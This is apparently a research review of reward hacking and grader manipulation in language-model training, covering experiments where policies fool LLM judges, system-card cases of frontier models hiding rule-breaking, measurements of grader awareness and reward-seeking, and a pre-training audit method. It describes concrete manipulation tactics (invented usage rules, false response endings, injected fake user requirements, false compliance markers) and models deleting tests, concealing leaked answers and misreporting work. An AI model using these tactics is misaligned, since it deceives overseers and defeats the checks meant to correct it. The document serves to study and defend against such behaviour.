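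Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold standard's, though it mainly reduced badly formatted output.

The judges then provided the rewards for training three kinds of policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to about 1,500 steps. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts as a reference check.

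Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Their gold-standard scores rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, but its scores collapsed at all four penalty strengths they tried.

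Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again approached the maximum training reward, but this time their gold-standard scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Such curves would usually suggest that the policies had become very good at following instructions.

In one example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The Llama policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write such text. It then added a line marking the end of its response but kept writing. After that line, it praised the refusal as correct and well explained, set out invented usage rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and repeated that the request broke the rules and that the refusal was right. The policy used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 answers the researchers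 inspected.

The strategy combines three kinds of manipulation. The false ending and the invented rules are embedded directives, the praise is an appeal, and the statement that the refusal complies with the rules is a false verification claim. Together they make a failure to do the task look like obedience to a higher authority.

In its written reasoning, the gold-standard judge cited the invented policy as if it were real, concluded that the essay was disallowed, and approved of the refusal for being clear and offering alternatives. It then noted "no adversarial content" and gave the answer a 9. The judge did follow the rule in its prompt to look for adversarial text, but only after it had accepted the text's central claim.

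### How the exploit carried over to the gold standard

The smaller judges' accuracy did not predict which runs would end this way. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge that gave the rewards | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
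| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | stayed low |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | stayed low |
| 8B, distilled, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | declined sharply |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | better, but below high effort |
| 4B, distilled, high reasoning effort | 85.9 | rose to very high levels |
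| 8B, distilled, high reasoning effort | 89.3 | rose to very high levels |

The judge in the second row used rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. It agreed with the gold standard more often than any other judge in the table, yet its policies' gold-standard scores still fell. The 4-billion-parameter judges with and without distillation differed by less than one point in agreement, but their policies ended up with very different gold-standard scores. A developer who chose among these judges by accuracy alone could not have predicted this difference.

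The judge's reasoning effort also affected the policies. The low-effort judge wrote about 43 tokens before each score, the medium one about 200 and the high one about 980. Policies trained under the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner than those under the medium one, but their gold-standard scores were lower. A distilled judge with only 1.7 billion parameters slowed the decline in the gold-standard score but did not prevent it.

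Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential for a good training judge. The same results can be read less favourably, because a judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, and text that persuades the copy is then likely to persuade the original. On this reading, distillation and longer reasoning raised the gold-standard score by making the copy more faithful, so the flaws that the policy found in the small judge were also present in the large one. The experiments do not directly test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table. If it is correct, a model is a poor reference check on a grader that learned to reason from it.

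Changing the gold-standard judge's prompt did not get it to detect the manipulation. The original prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and told the judge to rate adversarially written answers as very poor. Liu and colleagues had added these protections after seeing manipulative answers in preliminary runs. They later changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, described the new pattern specifically, and put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b is trained to prioritize. The paper does not report a score for each version of the prompt, so some versions may have reduced the effect without removing it.

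This result differs from the one in Wang's study, where new instructions exposed most of the empty claims. Those claims may have been easier to check. A judge can easily test a claim to have given a derivation by looking for the derivation, but it has no direct way to tell that a quoted platform rule is false if it cannot see the real rules.

### A high rank on a public benchmark

Shared reasoning cannot fully explain the exploit, because it also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts on subjects such as programming and mathematics. The scores below are roughly the share of comparisons a model won, after a correction for style.

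| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter scoring judge outranked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on creative writing. The model in the last row, which is from the same Llama generation and has almost nine times as many parameters, gives a sense of how implausible this is. The policy did much worse on the hard prompts, perhaps partly because of the judge's instructions. On those prompts, GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which could make a refusal harder to accept. The creative writing instructions don't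 require this step. The opponent and the subjects also differ, so this explanation is a guess.

Training with the *pairwise* judge, which compares two answers and picks the better one, removed the weakness on hard prompts. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare every pair. Without the correction for style, the policy won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts.

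When a user asked for a script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds, this policy wrote one instead of refusing and claimed to have tested it, although it could not run code. It then added dozens of false endings and a new version of the user's request, with formatting demands the user had never made. These demands exactly matched the policy's own answer, including its headings and its last word.

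GPT-4.1 treated the invented requirements as the user's. It repeated the policy's script in its own trial answer, then marked down o3-mini for using different headings and a different software library. In a pairwise comparison, an invented requirement helps the policy twice, because the grader credits the policy for meeting it and penalizes the opponent, which was never given it, for missing it.

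Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, although they too had earned high gold-standard scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the starting model. They used only GPT-4.1 to judge the benchmark, so the results do not show that models from other companies would accept the same text. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and newer judges may not accept it.

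A model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another without manipulating its grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the rubric-trained model of Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, which did better than its base model on Arena-Hard-V2 but worse on IFEval and IFBench, two tests of instruction-following. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found that training on creativity and empathy alone lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, so a conflict between those goals and instruction-following explains the drop at least as well as the model having learned to please judges. Telling which explanation is right would require reading the model's answers.

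### Whether a stronger judge is enough

Some evidence favours stronger judges. In Liu's runs, policies took longer to exploit larger non-reasoning judges. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the tricks that worked on the 3-billion-parameter judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one can therefore expect some existing manipulation to stop working.

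But this comparison favors the strong judge, because the dialogue policies were trained on the weak judge's scores and never on Opus's. A strong judge may resist tricks learned against another judge and still be fooled by a policy trained against it for a thousand steps. Liu's result is stronger evidence against the claim, because an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to write text that also misled two far more capable judges it had not trained against.

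A strong judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the training grader with a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. It separates cases where the training grader credits criteria that the panel rejects from cases where the rubric itself is at fault. In the second kind of case, even strong graders with the rubric preferred answers that judges without it rated worse overall, so applying the rubric more accurately does not correct the error.

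Manipulation can also look like ordinary text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on grade-school arithmetic against open-weight judges that had no reference answer, and the policies easily exploited the judges with ordinary wrong solutions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a related failure in a policy that learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about the policy's work. Accuracy improved at first, but much later in training the policy learned to make the evaluator answer yes for wrong solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem.

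The manipulation developed late in both this run and Liu's, so a short trial of a new judge could have ended before anything went wrong. Longer trials against strong judges take a lot of money or computing power. The dialogue researchers left Opus out of training because of its price and rate limits. Even with small reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for the judge and another 32 for the policy, and 1,200 steps took about five days.

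## Evidence from frontier models that reason about their graders

Most of the policies described so far were small research models, and reinforcement alone can explain what they wrote. But the largest production models were pretrained on text that describes how developers train and grade language models, so they might infer what their grader rewards and write to suit it, without first finding the right words by chance.

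Grader awareness, reward-seeking and grader manipulation are easy to confuse. *Grader awareness* means that a model's reasoning or internal state reflects that something will grade its work. *Reward-seeking* is a tendency to change behaviour according to what the model believes the grader rewards. *Grader manipulation* goes further: the model writes text that influences the grader without better work behind it, and in the most serious cases the text is meant to mislead. A student can know that an examiner will mark an essay, and write neatly because the examiner likes neat work, without trying to mislead the examiner by listing books he hasn't read.

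### A false marker of compliance

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes the clearest published case of misleading text from a production model. The instructions for one training task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable whose name and value falsely stated that it had used none. Nothing else in the script used this variable.

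The model's visible text never mentioned a grader. Anthropic looked for references to one in the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally at each token. It used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns the activations at one token into a short English description. At the false marker, the descriptions referred to a signal for "potential checkers" and a trick to hide intent from code-checking rules. At other points, they contained guesses about what the grader would inspect.

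These descriptions are suggestive, but a verbalizer can invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether the internal references to a grader caused the model to write the marker. The script itself is stronger evidence, because a variable that does nothing in the program can only affect a reader of the code. Even so, the model may have learned to write the marker because similar ones had earned rewards earlier in training, without any plan to deceive.

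In a second training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test file. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. Its final report said that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. About 10% of the verbalizer's descriptions concerned grading, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model's awareness of grading is unsurprising, since the prompt had told it that most of its reward came from fixing the failing tests. Anthropic also searched with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that researchers can label. It found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small to have learned one.

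A third case depends less on the verbalizer. During a real coding session inside Anthropic, an early version of the model ran a search that accidentally returned an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the number without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error, reasoning in its visible text that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone checking the result would have seen an estimate that looked honest.

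Anthropic describes both the unspoken reasoning about graders and the cover-ups as rare, and it found no such cover-ups in the final version. It selected these episodes from a very large number of transcripts because they were striking. They show that a production model can write such text, but not how often it does.

### Measuring awareness that the model does not express

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported an attempt to count such cases. Anthropic distinguished *nominal* grader awareness, in which the model only recognizes that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions, aiming to satisfy it.

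The main tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which contains a verbalizer like the one used on Mythos Preview. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and rebuild the original from the compressed form, which here is an English phrase. For each coding episode, Anthropic ran the NLA on the activations at 50 random model-written tokens and had a language model search the resulting phrases for references to grading. A Claude model then used a summary of the episode, the flagged phrases and the text around them to judge whether the episode showed unspoken awareness and, if so, what kind.

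Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by the risk that a policy would exploit a model-based grader. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk group, and the exploitative kind occurred almost nowhere else. The card shows the rates in charts without stating the numbers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 5% of sampled training episodes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

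The method can miss brief awareness of a grader. If references to a grader appear at 2% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them more than a third of the time. The method can also produce false positives, because an NLA can describe a grader that the model was not representing.

Anthropic therefore checked the results with a simpler method. It recorded the model's activations on a plain sentence about an assistant writing code and on versions that also mentioned a training episode, a grader or an exploited judge. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction in activation space, and Anthropic measured how closely the activations from real episodes lined up with it. They lined up more closely in the high-risk environments and, within those, in the episodes the NLA had flagged. This makes it unlikely that the pattern was an artifact of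 the NLA, although both methods could also respond to the topic of grading in general.

In the high-risk environments, awareness increased during training, and nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor read only the model's visible reasoning, searching for references to guidelines or instructions that did not appear in the task. (The invented usage policies in Liu's experiment were of this type, but there the trained models presented them to the judge.) This monitor also raised more flags as training went on. It flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did, so a developer who relied on the visible reasoning would have missed most of what the NLA found.

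Anthropic ran all of these measurements on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one, so the rates may not hold for the released model.

### Does the awareness change what the model writes?

A model could detect a grader without behaving any differently. To test this, Anthropic *steered* the model, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in its activations while it writes. The researchers subtracted three directions associated with grading: writing code that will be graded, exploiting an LLM judge, and using a style that exploits a judge. They kept the change small enough that output quality barely suffered, and ran a control with a direction unrelated to grading.

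In the high-risk environments, the model often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering against awareness made all three habits less frequent. It also lowered the reward for behaviour, most of all when Anthropic subtracted the direction for a judge-exploiting style. The code itself seemed to change little, although Anthropic did not measure this.

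This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model's internal representation of a grader affects the text the grader reads. The habits resemble the self-praise that research policies learned under rubrics. A model's claim to have followed instructions is an appeal to the grader, unless it is untrue, which makes it a false verification claim. Anthropic does not report how many of these claims were false. It considers the effects mostly superficial and saw no striking increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the model's awareness of the grader.

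Awareness cannot account for all of the effect, so other features of the training prompts must also trigger the habits. In another experiment, Anthropic made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured awareness dropped only modestly. Reinforcement could tie a style of writing directly to a type of prompt, without relying on a representation of a grader.

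Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's everyday use inside Anthropic, but the model still made false claims about its work. Anthropic's list of the model's shortcomings as a researcher includes a case in which it said it had tested work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to attribute its own code to a human to avoid a second review. The second case is close to grader manipulation, except that the model was trying to avoid a company's review process rather than influence a training grader.

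### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reading a model's activations shows what it represents, but a developer also needs to know whether the model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader changed. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because a model that pursues the reward behaves like one that pursues the developers' goal as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Sometimes, by chance or design, a prompt asks for one thing and suggests that the grader rewards another. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, asked a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

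Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a capable model may not accept a claim in its prompt as true. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that presented an invented fact about graders as true. This taught the model the fact in much the same way as it had learned others in pretraining.

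One changed belief would still prove little. Suppose the documents say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts writing more comprehensions, it may be seeking reward. It may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, which was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation. They trained two copies of the same model. In one, the grader rewards a feature $f$ and the other authority wants its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

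$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader rewards $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority wants the opposite, and the rate is how often the copy's output shows $f$. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, and a model that sides with the developers has a negative one.

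The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small and fairly flat. This suggests that the grader gap didn't grow just because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or become more obedient in general, since either change should have widened the other gaps too.

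*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the study, also tests honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to require it. The paper reports the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Grader gap |
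|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice often appeared explicitly in the late checkpoint's reasoning. When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more often than the earlier checkpoint, so a tester who looked only at that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The researchers found the same pattern in a second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

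To check that the gap measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained versions of two open-weight models to hack their rewards. In its version of gpt-oss-120b, the gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in its version of Kimi K2.5, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

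The o3 results come from a checkpoint without safety training, which nobody uses. OpenAI trains models further before release, and that training may well reduce the gap. It may also only teach the model that graders reward good behaviour, which would leave the disposition intact. The o3 results don't show which of these happens. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a finished model that anyone can download, is some evidence that reward-seeking can survive to release. But that gap concerns a harmless choice of coding style, and a model that writes loops the way a grader prefers might still refuse to break a promise, even if the grader favoured breaking it.

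Reward-seeking is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it believes good behaviour will be rewarded. The experiments covered coding style and honesty, but they included no documents saying that graders accept unsupported claims of having checked the work. Such documents would have tested more directly whether a model is disposed to manipulate graders.

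### A model that learned to cheat

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus products on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack its rewards and also misbehaved in other settings, but only when a test contained a clear grader or offered a high reward for misbehaviour. In those tests, it would take seriously harmful actions to satisfy the grader, and its reasoning strongly emphasised getting a high score. In tests with neither feature, the model appeared aligned.

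This matches the pattern in the late o3 checkpoint but is far more severe. The model also seemed to pursue reward only within the current task. The researchers found no sign that it cared about rewards beyond the current episode or about its own survival.

Anthropic made this model misaligned on purpose, so its behaviour is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same result. The company considers the model a plausible example of what a real run might have produced without its normal efforts to find and prevent reward hacking. The experiment shows that a model can learn a broad disposition to satisfy graders from many separate exploits. A developer who finds several small exploits in a run therefore has reason to worry about the model's behaviour on other tasks too.

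### Do the newest models still cheat?

In early December 2026, several news sites reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

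The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance, but the ranking among the leading models is less reliable. If each scenario has only one variant, each model gets 125 runs, so 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five.

The test also counts a different kind of behaviour from the one at issue here. Gray Swan looks for agents that tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent that never does these things could still flatter a judge or claim to have run a check it skipped.

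Other tests from the same year gave much less reassuring results. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A false denial is closer to grader manipulation than the cheating itself, because it is text that misleads whoever is checking. The Decoder reported that in an evaluation by the research group METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, cheated on software tests more than any model before it. The contrast with GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect real progress at OpenAI, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so their results cannot show how much.

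Rates vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an academic test of 13 models from four developers, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a far narrower range than Gray Swan's. All of these figures describe finished models, but grader manipulation begins in training. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance.

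Models' visible reasoning gives some idea of how they arrive at an exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader. It also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that justifies an exploit to itself this way may then give the grader the same justification.

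A low rate of cheating can depend on whether the model thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the internals of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, review transcripts of the model's behavioural tests. In 43% of them, evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. They also concern tests in general, and a model can recognise a test without having any view of what its grader rewards.

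*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model, cheated less when told it was in a benchmark. The model worked in a *honeypot*, an environment built to tempt it into cheating, and took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested one environment, and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, some of the improvement on recognisable tests comes from the model recognising them.

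Across all the honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models had tied in Gray Swan's test. In runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model gave a false account of its solutions. It said they used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The account seemed honest enough that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. The model also exploited a flawed scoring method on an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to traps it can recognise.

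## Checking the grader and the policy before training

A grader's false-positive rates alone do not show which of its flaws a policy will exploit. General-Verifier tends to accept gibberish, for example, but no policy exploited this. Lyu and colleagues propose that exploitation also depends on the policy's *propensity*, or how often it writes a given kind of text before training against the grader. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the grader accepts it, so an audit has to measure both.

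### The procedure

A developer can carry out the whole audit before training starts:

1. Collect kinds of text that should never earn a reward, such as empty symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates a system message.
2. Measure the grader's false-positive rate for each one on several hundred problems, using the same prompt and settings as in training.
3. Sample answers from the policy on the training prompts, and count how often each kind of text appears. This gives the propensity.
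4. Multiply the two rates. The product is the pattern's *exposure*, the share of all answers that will be wrongly rewarded examples of that pattern when training begins.
5. Rank the patterns by exposure.
6. Repair the grader or the policy where exposure is high, then measure both rates again.

Lyu and colleagues tested each string on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% as many as one of their training runs generates. They recommend testing the exact strings the policy writes, because a string's false-positive rate can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

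Suppose a run generates 256 answers per step. The policy claims special authority for its answer 2% of the time, and the grader accepts 60% of these claims. The policy promises a proof that never appears 1% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of these promises.

| | Claim of authority | Promised proof |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| Exposure | 1.2% | 0.9% |
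| Wrongly rewarded answers per step | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The claim of authority is likely to spread first because it earns more rewards per training step, although testing only the grader would make the promised proof look more dangerous.

### How well exposure predicted exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the original policy belonged to any of the study's fourteen families.

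The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with manipulative strings. Each family of strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every family appeared once at each share. They could then test a judge on the same string at three levels of the policy's propensity to produce it, which separates the effect of propensity from that of the judge's false-positive rate.

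The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three controls without seeding. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks on held-out problems. This happened in 12 runs.

Seeding all fourteen families replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to occur by accident. The researchers therefore did six further runs, each seeded with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher propensity.

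| Measure used to rank the patterns | Main runs where the top pattern was exploited first (of 12) | Two-pattern runs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Testing only the grader is still worthwhile. The researchers measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, and the grader's false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, so choosing the more accurate grader would have been worse than choosing at random.

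In the main runs, no pattern took hold if it earned fewer than 1.92 wrong rewards per step at the start. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 13 runs whose top pattern earned at least that many, and in none of the eight runs whose top pattern earned fewer. Both patterns in the worked example earned more than 1.92.

The patterns received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. At a constant 3.1 rewards per step, the claim of authority would reach that range in 76 to 262 steps, but in practice the rate increases as training reinforces the pattern. The curve Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs predicts onset at about step 89, with a 90% range of roughly 48 to 166. Onset in the six two-pattern runs always fell within the predicted ranges, but came about a third earlier than the central estimate.

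The figure of 1.92 is specific to this setup, which had one small policy, one batch size and 300 steps. If a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to take hold, one that earns one reward per step could do so in a longer run.

### Easy and hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. The policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in seven of the hard runs and in none of the easy ones, even though some patterns on easy problems earned up to 9.4 wrong rewards per step.

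On easy problems, an accepted exploit gets a smaller advantage and has to compete with many correct answers. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of all the policy's answers, the expected push on a pattern is proportional to

$$p \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $p$ is the propensity and FPR the false-positive rate. The push is positive only if the grader accepts the pattern more often than it accepts an average answer.

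In the worked example, suppose the grader accepts 21% of answers to hard problems. The claim of authority then scores 0.019 and the promised proof 0.017, so the claim of authority still ranks first. If the grader accepts 64% of answers to easy problems, the claim of authority scores −0.002 and the promised proof 0.005. Training would suppress the claim of authority, because the grader accepts it less often than an ordinary answer.

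This score ranked the first exploited pattern highest in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993). It needs only one more measurement, the grader's acceptance rate on the starting policy's answers.

Easy prompts may not protect against every kind of manipulation. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model earned reward for following writing instructions and a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The word was appearing in half of the answers after 38 training steps when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, and after 47 or 51 steps when they were trivial. This took 58 or 77 steps when the model could still improve at the task.

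The two results are compatible because a lone bracket replaces a correct answer and so competes with correct answers for reward, while the bonus word can appear in an answer that also does the task well. Flattery added to a good essay is more like the bonus word, so a developer shouldn't assume that easy prompts will limit it.

### Rare patterns

Even if a judge accepted all 19 of the original policy's manipulative answers, they would yield less than 0.03 rewards per step. This explains why the unseeded runs showed no exploitation, but it does not mean rare patterns are safe. In earlier studies, larger models learned to exploit graders with opening phrases and brackets without seeding, sometimes after hundreds of steps.

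Prime Intellect measured how a word's initial frequency affects its spread. A word that appeared in 1.6% of stories at the start took 18 steps to reach half of all stories, and one that appeared in 0.3% took 45. The rarest word, at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates because they seem to be counts of one, two and three in 640 samples. The learning rate was a hundred times higher than in the runs of Lyu and colleagues, so the step counts don't apply to those runs. The results suggest that rarity delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

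The number of answers sampled limits what an audit can rule out. If a pattern never appears in $n$ answers, its propensity is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 4,000 answers that bound is 0.075%, or at most 0.19 rewards per step. A developer would need about 28,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the original policy's manipulative answers.

*Importance sampling*, the main candidate for a method that needs less compute, has been unreliable so far. EleutherAI, a research group, tried it on coding exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the resulting estimates of the exploit rate were 100 to 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned exploiting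 anything, so the chosen openings didn't capture how exploits usually arose.

The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but the test mainly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on other data, which is much easier than forecasting a reinforcement learning run.

### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

A policy's propensity to cheat can change sharply when a developer fine-tunes it before reinforcement learning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the problem or the test that checks it. This is tampering with the grading system, but training data could affect a model's propensity to persuade a grader in the same way.

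The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The filter could not remove them because it checked only whether a solution passed the test.

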